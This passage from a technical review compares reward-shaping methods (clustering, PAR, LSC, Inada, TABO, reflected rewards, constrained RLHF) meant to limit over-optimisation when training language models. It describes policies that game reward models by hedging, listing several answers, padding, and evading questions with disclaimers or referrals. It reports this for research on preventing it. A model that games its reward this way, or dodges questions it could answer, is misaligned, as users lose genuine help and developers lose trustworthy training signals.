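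They then trained reward models on a mixture of two preferences. Most comparisons favoured answers that followed instructions, and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the comparisons favoured hedging, a policy trained on the raw score learned to hedge excessively and became worse at following instructions. Clustering limited both effects. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging, but failed badly when 20% did. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping then discarded the signal for following instructions instead of containing the exploit.

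A broader test used an 8-billion-parameter model with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, with three seeds for each. Clustering improved 10 of 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation, and the paper counts none of the others as a significant decline. But at least one run failed. With one reward model and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run began answering the examples in its prompt instead of the actual question. The standard deviation was then 28.3 points, so the decline did not count as significant. With another reward model, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 45.1%, still below the model's 47.2% before training.

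Clustering ties answers with similar scores anywhere on the scale, while clipping ties all answers above the threshold, however far apart they are. An exploit with an exceptionally high score therefore keeps the top rank under clustering. If three ordinary answers score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and an exploit scores 12, ranking them in two clusters and normalising the ranks gives the exploit an advantage of 1.73, the same as normalising the original scores. Clustering is more useful against small, persistent biases that group normalisation would otherwise magnify. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

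Adding finer distinctions to a reward has the opposite risk. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma advises checking whether rewards vary within groups, and then giving partial credit so that some wrong answers earn more than others. The F1 score is a common form of partial credit for short factual answers. It combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced.

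Rewarding F1 gives training a direction, but the policy can exploit it. Suppose a question has four equally plausible one-word answers. A model that picks one is right a quarter of the time, so its F1 score averages 0.25. A model that lists all four scores 0.40 because it always includes the right word, though its answer is never exactly correct. Training on F1 would therefore favour the list. Once a policy begins to game a reward with several parts, Verma's next step is to make the reward depend on whether the answer is correct. That prevents this exploit, but if correctness becomes all-or-nothing, a hard question on which every answer is wrong produces a tie again.

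## Smoothly saturating rewards

A smoothly saturating reward avoids exact ties, because a higher score always earns more. But the reward rises more slowly at high scores, so the policy gains little from pushing a high score higher. The designer has to choose where the reward starts to flatten, how quickly it flattens and whether to flatten it at low scores too.

### Preference as Reward

In Fu and colleagues' comparison of eight treatments, the best final policy came from their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR). It computes the reward for an answer in three steps:

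1. The model from which training started writes a reference answer to the same prompt, and the reward model scores it.
2. The reward model scores the policy's answer, and the program subtracts the reference score.
3. The program passes the difference through the sigmoid function, and the result is the reward.

For example, if the reference answer scores 1, a new answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 3 gets 0.88, and one that scores 7 gets 0.998. With several reference answers, PAR computes a sigmoid for each and averages them.

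Reward models usually learn from human comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the sigmoid of A's score minus B's. PAR's reward can therefore be read as the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the new answer to the reference.

Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid to satisfy two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because extreme rewards make it hard for the critic to learn. It should also rise rapidly at first and then level off, because the team found low scores relatively safe to optimise and high scores easier to exploit.

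A test of the fast-start principle used a sigmoid three times as steep as PAR's and shifted three points to the right. Its slope is about 0.0004 at a difference of zero, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The slope peaks at 0.75 at a difference of 3, and the reward then levels off abruptly. The policy trained with this reward had lower win rates early in training and exploited the reward model later.

### Why the score needs a reference

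Subtracting the reference score, or centring, starts the policy on the steep part of the curve. The policy begins as a copy of the model that wrote the reference answers, so the score differences initially cluster around zero. In Fu and colleagues' tests, centred functions consistently gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. One reference answer per prompt was enough, since runs with one to ten references progressed similarly.

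Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* why the raw score is a poor input for any such curve. The level of the scores is arbitrary because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the model's predictions.

Suppose one prompt's answers score between −1 and 1 and another's score between 9 and 11. Without centring, the sigmoid rises by 0.46 across the first range and by 0.0001 across the second. The policy would learn almost nothing from the second prompt, although the reward model's scores for its answers are spread just as widely.

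In *SHIFT* (2026), an uncentred sigmoid stalled the training of a video generator. The reward models are classifiers whose raw scores can be very large in either direction, which puts the sigmoid close to 0 or 1. For instance, scores of −8 and −6 become 0.0003 and 0.0025. The method computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward, so they were close to zero. The researchers returned to the raw scores and clipped the advantages to a fixed range, which limits the strength of each update but keeps the incentive to raise the score.

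### A limit on the variance of returns

Fu and colleagues' critic predicts the return, the sum of future rewards discounted by a factor of γ per token. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

The absolute value of the return is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the return lies in an interval of length 2/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of length L has a variance of at most L²/4, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

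With γ = 0.999, as in the paper's experiments, the bound is 1,000,000. This is far too loose to explain much, because it allows every token a reward close to 1. In practice, PAR gives its reward only at the last token, and the other tokens carry only the KL penalty. PAR's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of that reward is at most 1/4. The proof uses only the sigmoid's limits, so it applies equally to a clip with a fixed floor and ceiling.

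The hypothesis is that the bound improves stability because widely varying returns would make the critic's estimates less accurate, and those errors would then destabilise the policy, as in the robot experiments by Zhang, Wang and Gao. Fu and colleagues point to the critic's loss, which was lower and steadier with PAR. Part of that difference comes from the scale of the rewards, since dividing every reward by 10 would divide the squared error by 100 without improving the predictions. Comparing algorithms that use a critic with GRPO, which has none, is a better test.

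### Four models and three algorithms

For this comparison, Fu and colleagues used about 43,000 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each policy's answers to 256 test prompts against the starting model's. The table shows how the win rate developed under the unshaped score and under PAR.

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
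|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped: declines after about 10,000 steps. PAR: improves steadily | Unshaped: collapses to 0.40. PAR: stays near 0.74 | Both stable, with slight late over-optimisation |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped: collapses to 0. PAR: stable | Unshaped: collapses from about 0.5 to 0. PAR: improves modestly | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Unshaped: collapses. PAR: stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Unshaped: falls from about 0.68 to 0.52. PAR: ends near 0.62 |
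| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped: ends near 0.84. PAR: ends near 0.81 |

When unshaped runs collapsed, the proxy reward could fall along with the win rate. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate declined, then dropped to about 1.7. A policy that had only found an exploit would have kept its high proxy reward, so the drop suggests that the updates had become unstable, as the critic hypothesis predicts.

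No GRPO run collapsed like this. Gemma2-9B is the cleanest comparison because both algorithms used the same policy learning rate and amount of training. Without shaping, the PPO policy's win rate fell to zero, while the GRPO policy's declined only slightly. On the other models, the two learning rates differed by factors of 3 to 20, so differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret.

Reward normalization may be another reason, besides the missing critic, why PAR matters less under GRPO. The GRPO implementation in these experiments divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which widens the small gaps between saturated rewards again. Running GRPO without that division would help separate the two explanations, but Fu and colleagues do not report such a run.

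On Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, PAR slowed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. It finished 0.10 ahead, a little more than two standard errors for 256 test prompts. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped score led PAR by 0.03, only about one standard error, so the two may be equally good.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, was a strong competitor to PAR. It reached a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above both GRPO runs, and 0.77 on Qwen3-4B-Base, where A2C had hardly improved. However, PPO with PAR beat DPO on Gemma2-2B.

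Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons themselves, drawn from all stages of the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of them and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78.0% of the examples and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 between the two researchers and 0.45 between each of them and GPT-5-nano. These results support the reported win rate for that run, but they don't directly check the comparison with unshaped training, because the sample included no answers from a policy trained that way.

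### How far PAR's protection goes

When Fu and colleagues extended their main experiment to a second pass through the data, PAR kept a high and fairly stable win rate, unlike Minmax and WARM. They describe this as delaying exploitation, but acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on peak performance, measured by the win rate of a run's best checkpoint.

The main benefit is therefore a longer period in which a developer can stop training and get a good policy. In the experiments, the reward levelled off during this period, so a developer could use the plateau as a signal to stop without running an external judge. This works only if the plateau comes before the reward model becomes misleading.

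In one of their measurements, the reward model's estimated preference tracked the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 only up to about 0.8, which suggests that the reward model may become misleading quite early. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore continues to reward higher scores for some distance after they have stopped being reliable.

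How strongly it does so depends on the KL penalty. At the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 0.005, the weight in the main experiment, the following factors show how much an answer's probability grows when its score rises by one point:

| Rise in score above the reference | PAR | Unchanged score |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | about 10¹³ | about 10⁸⁷ |
| From 4 to 5 | 9.6 | about 10⁸⁷ |
| From 8 to 9 | 1.04 | about 10⁸⁷ |

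With such a weak penalty, the protection becomes substantial only around 4 points above the reference, and the incentive to go further has almost disappeared by 8 points.

Flattening high scores also has a drawback when the reward model ranks the best answers correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives how errors at different levels of answer quality affect the trade-off between true reward and KL divergence, and finds that errors among the best answers matter most. Suppose, for example, that scores under the reference model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that β is 0.1. The optimal policy then takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half. The ranking at the top therefore largely determines what the policy produces, and ranking errors in the bottom half hardly matter.

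Saturation flattens the reward model's highest scores, which prevents a lot of damage if the model's ranking there is mostly wrong, but gives up much of what training could have gained if the ranking is right. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it accurately ranks high-quality answers, so improving how the model ranks those answers is an alternative to flattening their scores.

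Fu and colleagues tested PAR only on dialogue, where DPO already works well, and left reasoning tasks to future work. They also did not determine how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

### The logarithm of a preference

The log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC), which Wang and colleagues proposed before PAR, flattens high scores but not low ones. They derive it from a goal for training. An answer counts as good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer, and the ideal policy produces answers with the probabilities

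π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the distribution of the starting model's good answers. A smaller β favours good answers more strongly.

Training with a KL penalty leads to π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(f(y)/β), where f is the reward. The two formulas agree if f is the logarithm of P(good | y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is the sigmoid of the score difference, so the reward should be

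f = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

With a single reference score, this reward is the logarithm of PAR's reward. It approaches zero from below as the score rises and has no lower limit. Below the reference, it is nearly a straight line with slope 1. An answer 4 points above the reference earns −0.02, one 4 points below earns −4.02, and one 20 points below earns −20.

The transformation keeps training from strongly favoring answers that are only slightly better. Suppose a person would prefer one answer to the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Both are clearly good enough, but training on the unchanged score with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10. With LSC, the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model could reliably distinguish two such answers.

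The experiments with LSC used PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. For helpfulness, the reference was a high percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". A larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Both judges gave the policy trained with LSC a higher win rate than the one trained on the unchanged score at every KL distance from the starting model.

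Policies trained on the unchanged score increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists, and responded to sensitive questions by telling the user to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. LSC also reduced both shortcuts. At equal KL distance, the LSC policies produced fewer answers with very high proxy scores and fewer with very low ones. They produced fewer low-scoring answers because LSC is steeper at low scores, so improving a poor answer raises the reward more than improving a good one by the same amount.

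Neither part of the transformation worked alone. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the theory, because subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves the KL optimum unchanged. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the original score.

### Adding rewards for different qualities

The logarithm also helps combine rewards when an answer must be good in several respects. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and the answer, the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the LSC rewards gives the logarithm of this combined probability.

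One answer might beat the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their unchanged scores have equal sums, so training on those sums does not shift the odds between the two answers. Training with LSC at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the other by 1.8.

Adding PAR rewards would not have the same effect. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 of being good in two respects would get a total of 1, as would an answer with 0.5 and 0.5, although the second is about 25 times as likely to be good in both. PAR flattens low scores, so a success on one quality can make up for a serious failure on the other. LSC's lack of a lower limit is therefore an advantage when combining rewards.

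Wang and colleagues compared summed LSC rewards with the best weighted sum of unchanged scores. An answer won if it was above the starting model's median on both qualities. LSC did better in best-of-n selection with up to 191 answers. Transforming a single reward could not have helped there, because it keeps the order of answers, but transforming two rewards before adding them changes the order. LSC also did better in PPO training, even close to the starting model, where over-optimisation had hardly begun, and its lead grew much larger as training moved further from the starting model.

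### Why LSC failed in another experiment

These results seem to conflict with Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which LSC did not prevent over-optimisation, though the problem was much milder than with the unchanged score. Without the correction for length, the final LSC policy still had a win rate of 53.79% against the starting model.

Wang and colleagues compare policies at the same KL distance, so they measure how much quality a policy gains for a given amount of change, while Fu and colleagues compare policies after the same amount of training. A reward can give better answers at every KL distance and still let the policy move so far during training that the answers get worse.

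The KL penalty probably contributed. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005 for all eight treatments. The settings Wang and colleagues list for LSC on helpfulness correspond to weights between about 0.02 and 0.14, so the weakest of these penalties was about four times as strong. The models, prompts and judges also differed, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

Fu and colleagues used the same penalty for PAR and LSC, but PAR resisted exploitation better. Measured from the same reference, the two rewards have almost identical slopes at high scores, so the difference more likely comes from lower scores. When an answer improves from 4 points below the reference to well above it, the LSC reward increases by about 4 points and the PAR reward by less than 1. The same penalty therefore restrains a policy trained with LSC less.

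Very bad answers may also have disrupted the critic's training under LSC. An incoherent answer 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20 under LSC but almost exactly 0 under PAR, and a few rewards that low can dominate the critic's squared error. This explanation would fit the principle that rewards should be bounded on both sides, but neither paper tests it by adding a floor to LSC.

### A utility function from economics

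*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Inada conditions from economics to combine rewards. These conditions describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good, such as bread. More bread always helps, but each extra piece helps less. The benefit of another piece grows without limit as the supply approaches zero, and approaches zero as the supply becomes unlimited.

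Their Inada Reward Transformation uses a function of this kind above a threshold c and a straight line below it:

- b(r − c) for r ≤ c,
- [(r − c + 1)^(1−g) − 1]/(1 − g) for r > c.

The penalty factor b sets how steeply the reward falls for bad answers, and g sets how quickly it flattens for good ones. When g = 1, the upper part becomes ln(r − c + 1). The lower part is a straight line, so a bad answer loses b points of reward for every point its score drops, however bad it already is. This also means that the whole function doesn't meet the condition of an unlimited slope near zero.

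A search over a few settings selected b = 2, g = 1 and c = 0. With these values, the reward is 2r for negative scores and ln(r + 1) for positive ones. The logarithm flattens but has no upper limit, so this reward does not strictly saturate. The reward has an upper limit, 1/(g − 1), only when g is above 1. The table compares the slopes at different distances from the threshold or reference.

| Reward | 4 points below | 1 point above | 4 points above | 8 points above |
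|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| LSC | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Inada, chosen setting | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

After a rise of eight points, the Inada reward is more than 300 times as steep as the other two transformed rewards, but it still weakens exploitation. With the KL weight of 0.2 that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, raising an answer's score from 4 to 9 multiplies its probability under the optimal policy by 32. If the untransformed score were the reward, the factor would be about 7 × 10¹⁰.

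The new policy was trained on the sum of the transformed harmlessness reward and the unchanged helpfulness reward. The baseline was trained on the sum of both unchanged rewards. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged the answers. On harmlessness, the judge preferred the new policy in about 34% of comparisons and the baseline in 11%, with 55% ties. On helpfulness, the new policy won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties.

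The baseline had learned to exploit its rewards. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with friendly phrases, a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor, but it didn't name any toppings. The policy trained with the transformation suggested onions and garlic powder.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the steeper penalty, and little from the flattening. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by removing each in turn. The preference rates below count a tie as half a win over the baseline.

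| Transformation of the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and flattening | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Steeper penalty only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Flattening only | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Without the flattening, harmlessness fell a little and helpfulness rose by more. With the flattening alone, the policy often avoided answering, and helpfulness dropped sharply. It isn't obvious from the formula why this happened, since flattening reduces the reward for being even more harmless. The baseline gave both rewards equal weight, so a well-chosen weighted sum might have achieved a similar improvement. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, searched for the best weights in their baseline.

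### A log-sigmoid under another name

Weng and colleagues call their bounded reward for image and video generators Target-Aware Bounded Optimization (TABO). Its function is the one behind Target-Aware GRPO. For a raw score R, a target T and a width η, the reward is

B(R) = −η · softplus((T − R)/η),

where softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z). This turns out to be a rescaled log-sigmoid. The sigmoid of x is 1/(1 + e^−x), so its logarithm is −log(1 + e^−x), or −softplus(−x). Setting x = (R − T)/η gives

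B(R) = η · log sigmoid((R − T)/η).

With η = 1, this is the LSC reward with T in place of the reference score. Weng and colleagues do not cite Wang and colleagues, and seem to have derived the function independently.

Increasing η widens the bend, and the identity shows that it also reduces the effective weight of a KL penalty. Under that penalty, the optimum depends on B/β, which equals log sigmoid((R − T)/η) divided by β/η. Doubling η therefore halves the scaled score R/η, the scaled target T/η and the effective penalty weight β/η.

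TABO uses one target for all prompts, whereas LSC has a reference score for each. A single target is reasonable for TABO because its scores come from a classifier trained on labelled examples. A score of 0 always means a 50% probability that the desired attribute is present, so the scores don't have the arbitrary offsets of a model trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues derive log sigmoid(R), which corresponds to T = 0 and η = 1, as the right reward for such a classifier. Weng and colleagues instead set the target and width from the scores of real examples that have the attribute.

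TABO was tested with VADER, which does not use policy-gradient updates. VADER computes how the reward changes with each of the generator's parameters by working backwards through the steps that turn noise into a video. The slope of B multiplies the gradient of the raw score, so the gradient shrinks where B flattens, and VADER has no group normalisation to undo this.

The generator had 14 billion parameters. The desired style, Japanese animation, and the measures were the same as in the test of Target-Aware GRPO.

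| Measure | Before training | Raw score | TABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style strength, mean percentile | 59.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Style strength, weakest fifth of videos (upper limit) | 43.4 | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| VBench: consistency of subject | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| VBench: amount of motion | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| VBench: aesthetic quality | 0.666 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| VideoScore2, mean | 3.876 | 3.913 | 4.001 |
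| Added style when the prompt did not ask for it | 0 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

TABO kept 92% of the raw score's gain in mean style strength and 82% of its gain among the weakest fifth of videos. It did better than the raw score on the four quality measures and added less style where the prompt did not ask for it. The videos still lost almost a third of their motion as a side effect. In separate runs on two image styles, image quality declined late in training with the raw score but not with TABO.

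For the video comparison, Weng and colleagues chose the checkpoint from each run with the strongest style on validation prompts. The TABO checkpoint has slightly weaker style and higher quality, but stopping the raw-score run earlier might have produced a similar balance. A comparison at equal style strength, like the comparison of LSC at equal KL distance, would show whether the reward's shape improves the trade-off between style and quality or only stops the generator at a better point on it.

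## Reflected rewards and penalties for scoring too high

Clipping and saturation reduce the gain from scoring above the threshold c, but neither pushes a policy that has already overshot back down. Reflection does this by lowering the reward as the score rises further. The argument for it is that, beyond some point, a higher score is evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

In the earlier example, an honest strategy's scores average 2 and an exploit's average 10, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. With a clip at c = 2, the exploit earned 2.00 and the honest strategy 1.60. The reflected reward equals c minus the distance between the score and c. This distance averages 0.80 for the honest strategy, which therefore earns 1.20, while the exploit earns −6. Reflection also steers a policy that has already learned the exploit away from it, because lowering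 scores increases the average reward once more than half of them lie above c.

No published experiment seems to compare a reflected reward directly with a clipped one, so the case for reflection depends on its premises and on tests of related methods. Searching for such a comparison is difficult because "reflection" in work on language models usually means that a model reviews and corrects its own answer.

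### How high a score must be to count as evidence

A score above c is not enough to suggest an exploit. Suppose that one answer in a thousand uses the exploit above and the rest are honest. Half of the honest answers score more than 2, and reflection at c = 2 penalises them all. Only one in a thousand of the answers that score 6 is an exploit, compared with about three in four of those that score 7. An answer is more likely to be an exploit than honest once its score exceeds about 6.9, which is far above the honest average.

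Moving the threshold up to that point creates another problem. Reflection mirrors scores around c, so with c at 6, an exploit that scores 10 receives 2, the same as an honest answer that scores 2. With c at 7, the exploit receives 4, more than the honest answer. In general, an exploit with score e earns less than an honest answer with score h only if c is below their midpoint, (h + e)/2. A steeper decline can make up for a higher threshold. If the reward falls by k points for every point above c, the exploit earns less than the honest answer when k is greater than (c − h)/(e − c). In this example, with c at 7, k must be greater than 5/3.

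Evidence from real reward models is mixed on whether a very high score is a sign of exploitation. In Gui and colleagues' data, the highest-scoring answers were rarely less accurate than the average answer, so reflecting their scores would usually have penalised better answers. However, those answers came from policies that had not been trained against the reward models. Fu and colleagues did train their policies this way, and several began to exploit the reward model once their scores were high enough. A high score is therefore probably better evidence of exploitation late in training than early.

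A single threshold for all prompts is especially risky, because the level of the scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts. Suppose the answers to a prompt score between 9 and 11. Clipping at 2 gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. Reflecting at 2 gives them rewards between −5 and −7, and the lowest-scoring answer gets the highest reward. Subtracting the score of a reference answer first, as PAR does, would remove most of this risk.

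### The best answer is the one that scores c

Under a reflected reward, the highest reward goes to outputs that score exactly c. If c is 2, a better answer that scores 3 earns 1, while a padded answer that scores 2 earns 2. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the better one by about 22,000. Clipping at 2 would not change the odds, because both answers would earn 2.

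Honest improvement beyond c therefore lowers the reward. As the honest strategy's average score rises from 2 to 3 and then to 4, its reflected reward falls from 1.20 to 0.83 and then to −0.02, while its clipped reward rises towards 2. Reflection is designed to stop progress at c, and if c is below what the starting model already achieves, training lowers its scores.

Reflection also favours reliability more strongly than clipping does. An exploit that scores 2 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.1 earns 1.96 under the clip, which is 0.36 more than the honest strategy. Under reflection it earns 1.92, but its lead grows to 0.72.

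Reflection can bring a high score down, but it doesn't determine how the answer changes. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of 1.5 points for quality and 2 for padding. Training can bring the total of 3.5 down to 2 by removing three quarters of the padding, or by removing all the quality and keeping the padding. Both changes earn the full reward. A policy could also keep a powerful exploit and add enough errors to cancel its effect on the score. The KL penalty is smaller for whichever change keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

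### Outliers and floors

Reflection turns large scores into large negative rewards, which could disturb a critic as the uncapped speed penalties did in Zhang, Wang and Gao's robot experiments. GRPO has no critic, but an outlier can still make the advantages of the other answers in its group nearly equal. For example, with c = 2, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100 become rewards of 1, 2, 1 and −96. After group normalisation, the advantages are +0.57, +0.59, +0.57 and −1.73, so the answer that scored 2 gets barely more credit than those that scored 1 and 3. With a floor of −2 on the reward, the advantages become +0.33, +1.00, +0.33 and −1.67.

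But a floor makes the reward flat at the highest scores, where correction is most needed. With c at 2 and the floor at −2, every score above 6 earns −2. A policy whose answers all score around 10 then receives the same reward for each, and only the KL penalty pulls it back. A reward that declines with the logarithm of the overshoot, c − ln(1 + r − c), might avoid both problems, though this is untested. It turns a score of 10 into −0.2 and a score of 100 into −2.6, and it keeps some slope everywhere.

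### Holding the average score at a target

Of the methods that have been tested, the closest to reflection steers a policy's average score towards a target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two proxy rewards. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the words and phrasing of the real next line, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise.

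Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other measures of word overlap and diversity in place of the true reward. When they maximised either proxy alone without a KL penalty, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value where the score peaked its proxy point. The two proxies are correlated, so their best values depend on each other. To find a joint optimum, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from these runs and took its highest point, which gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

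They enforced the targets with Lagrange multipliers, weights that the algorithm adjusts during training. If vᵢ is the policy's expected total for proxy i and θᵢ its target, the policy maximises

v₀ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where v₀ is the main objective and μᵢ is the multiplier. The algorithm raises μᵢ when vᵢ is below the target and lowers it when vᵢ is above.

Whether a multiplier can turn the proxy into a penalty depends on the type of constraint:

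- If the proxy must reach at least θ, the multiplier cannot fall below zero. Once the policy meets the target, the proxy's weight shrinks towards zero, but a higher score never costs anything.
- If the proxy must equal θ, the multiplier can take either sign. While the average stays above θ, the multiplier keeps falling, and once it is negative, the policy loses reward for scoring higher.
- If the policy maximises the proxy with weight α but must keep it at or below θ, the multiplier's term counts against the proxy. The net weight is α − μ, which becomes negative when μ exceeds α.

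The penalty begins only when the multiplier falls below zero, which can be some time after the average crosses the target. Suppose the intent average is 0.50 and the target is 0.48. Each update lowers the multiplier in proportion to the excess of 0.02. If the multiplier was well above zero, the policy continues to earn reward for higher scores until the multiplier reaches zero. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this lag by using little or no momentum in the updates, and limited the multipliers' influence by passing them through bounded functions. The function for the equality constraint ranges from −1 to 1.

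They compared four new methods with PPO. All the results below come from training curves, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the proxies, with a KL limit | Lower evaluation score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance of each proxy from its target | Lower evaluation score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
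| μ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence while each proxy is at least at its target | Near the top, but the intent score kept rising past its target |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum while no proxy exceeds its target, with a KL limit | Kept the proxies below their targets, but training was less stable and the evaluation score lower |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence while each proxy equals its target | Best at the end, by a small margin |

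To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten preliminary runs each, the same number they had needed to find the proxy points. They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds, and ξ-PPO remained more stable.

These results offer only weak support for penalising high scores. μ-PPO did almost as well as ξ-PPO, even though only ξ-PPO's multipliers can become negative. Most of the improvement over PPO must therefore come from something they share, such as adjusting the weights during training or making closeness to the original model the main goal. The overshoot penalty can account for at most the small final difference between the two methods. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that μ-PPO's excess intent score may have contributed to it.

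PPO-SAT is the method most like reflection, because its reward peaks at the target and falls on both sides. (The "SAT" stands for constraint satisfaction, not saturation.) The paper's pseudocode applies the squared distance to each output's score, which makes little sense for the intent reward because an individual intent score can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, the penalty is 0.48², or 0.23, for a mismatch and 0.52², or 0.27, for a match. Taken literally, the pseudocode therefore gives the wrong intent a slightly higher reward. Moskovitz and colleagues do not discuss this, but it may be one reason why PPO-SAT did worse than the multipliers, which compare the target with an average.

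A constraint on the average score can miss rare exploits. A policy that scores 10 on one answer in five and 0 on the others averages 2, so it satisfies a target of 2 exactly. A reflected reward with c = 2 would penalize the exploit by giving each high-scoring answer −6.

ξ-PPO did better with targets at the joint proxy points than with targets 10% above or below them, or at the proxy points found for each reward separately. With targets that were too low, the evaluation score rose quickly but levelled off early, and with targets that were too high, the policy over-optimised the proxies. Another version searched for good targets within a single run by periodically measuring the evaluation score, and achieved strong results with much less total computation. In a test with three proxies, it outperformed PPO with a third of the total training steps.

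All these methods need some access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues built their evaluation score so that it would rise and then fall as each proxy increased. Their experiment therefore shows that targets can work when the evaluation score reliably starts to fall at a particular proxy score, but it cannot show how often human judgments follow this pattern.

### A steady score and changing quality

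A later test on larger models suggests that the proxy score may be a poor marker of over-optimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the oracle and trained three proxy reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on its labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B, already trained to follow instructions. One baseline, constrained PPO, kept the proxy reward below a threshold they had found by experiment.

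The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. They add that the Lagrange multipliers made training unstable.

We would expect this from the example of quality and padding. If quality contributes 1.5 points and padding 0.5, the score is 2. If quality then falls to 0.5 and padding rises to 1.5, the score is still 2. A method that controls only the total cannot detect this change. Reflection has the same limitation, because every answer that scores c is optimal under it.

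Dai and colleagues' own method instead checks whether an answer is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They trained each reward model to predict the text of its training examples as well as to score answers. They count an answer as unsupported if it contains a token to which the reward model assigns almost no probability. When they compared answers generated during reinforcement learning with answers from the original model, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones.

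Their method lowers the critic's value for unsupported tokens to the minimum and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, so a high score that rests on familiar text can keep its full reward. Both the proxy and gold rewards rose throughout training with all three reward models, and the final policy had a higher win rate than any baseline. However, the researchers acknowledge that the method cannot help when the reward model is wrong about familiar answers. The gold reward also comes from a model, which is more consistent than real people.

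### Penalties for detected exploits

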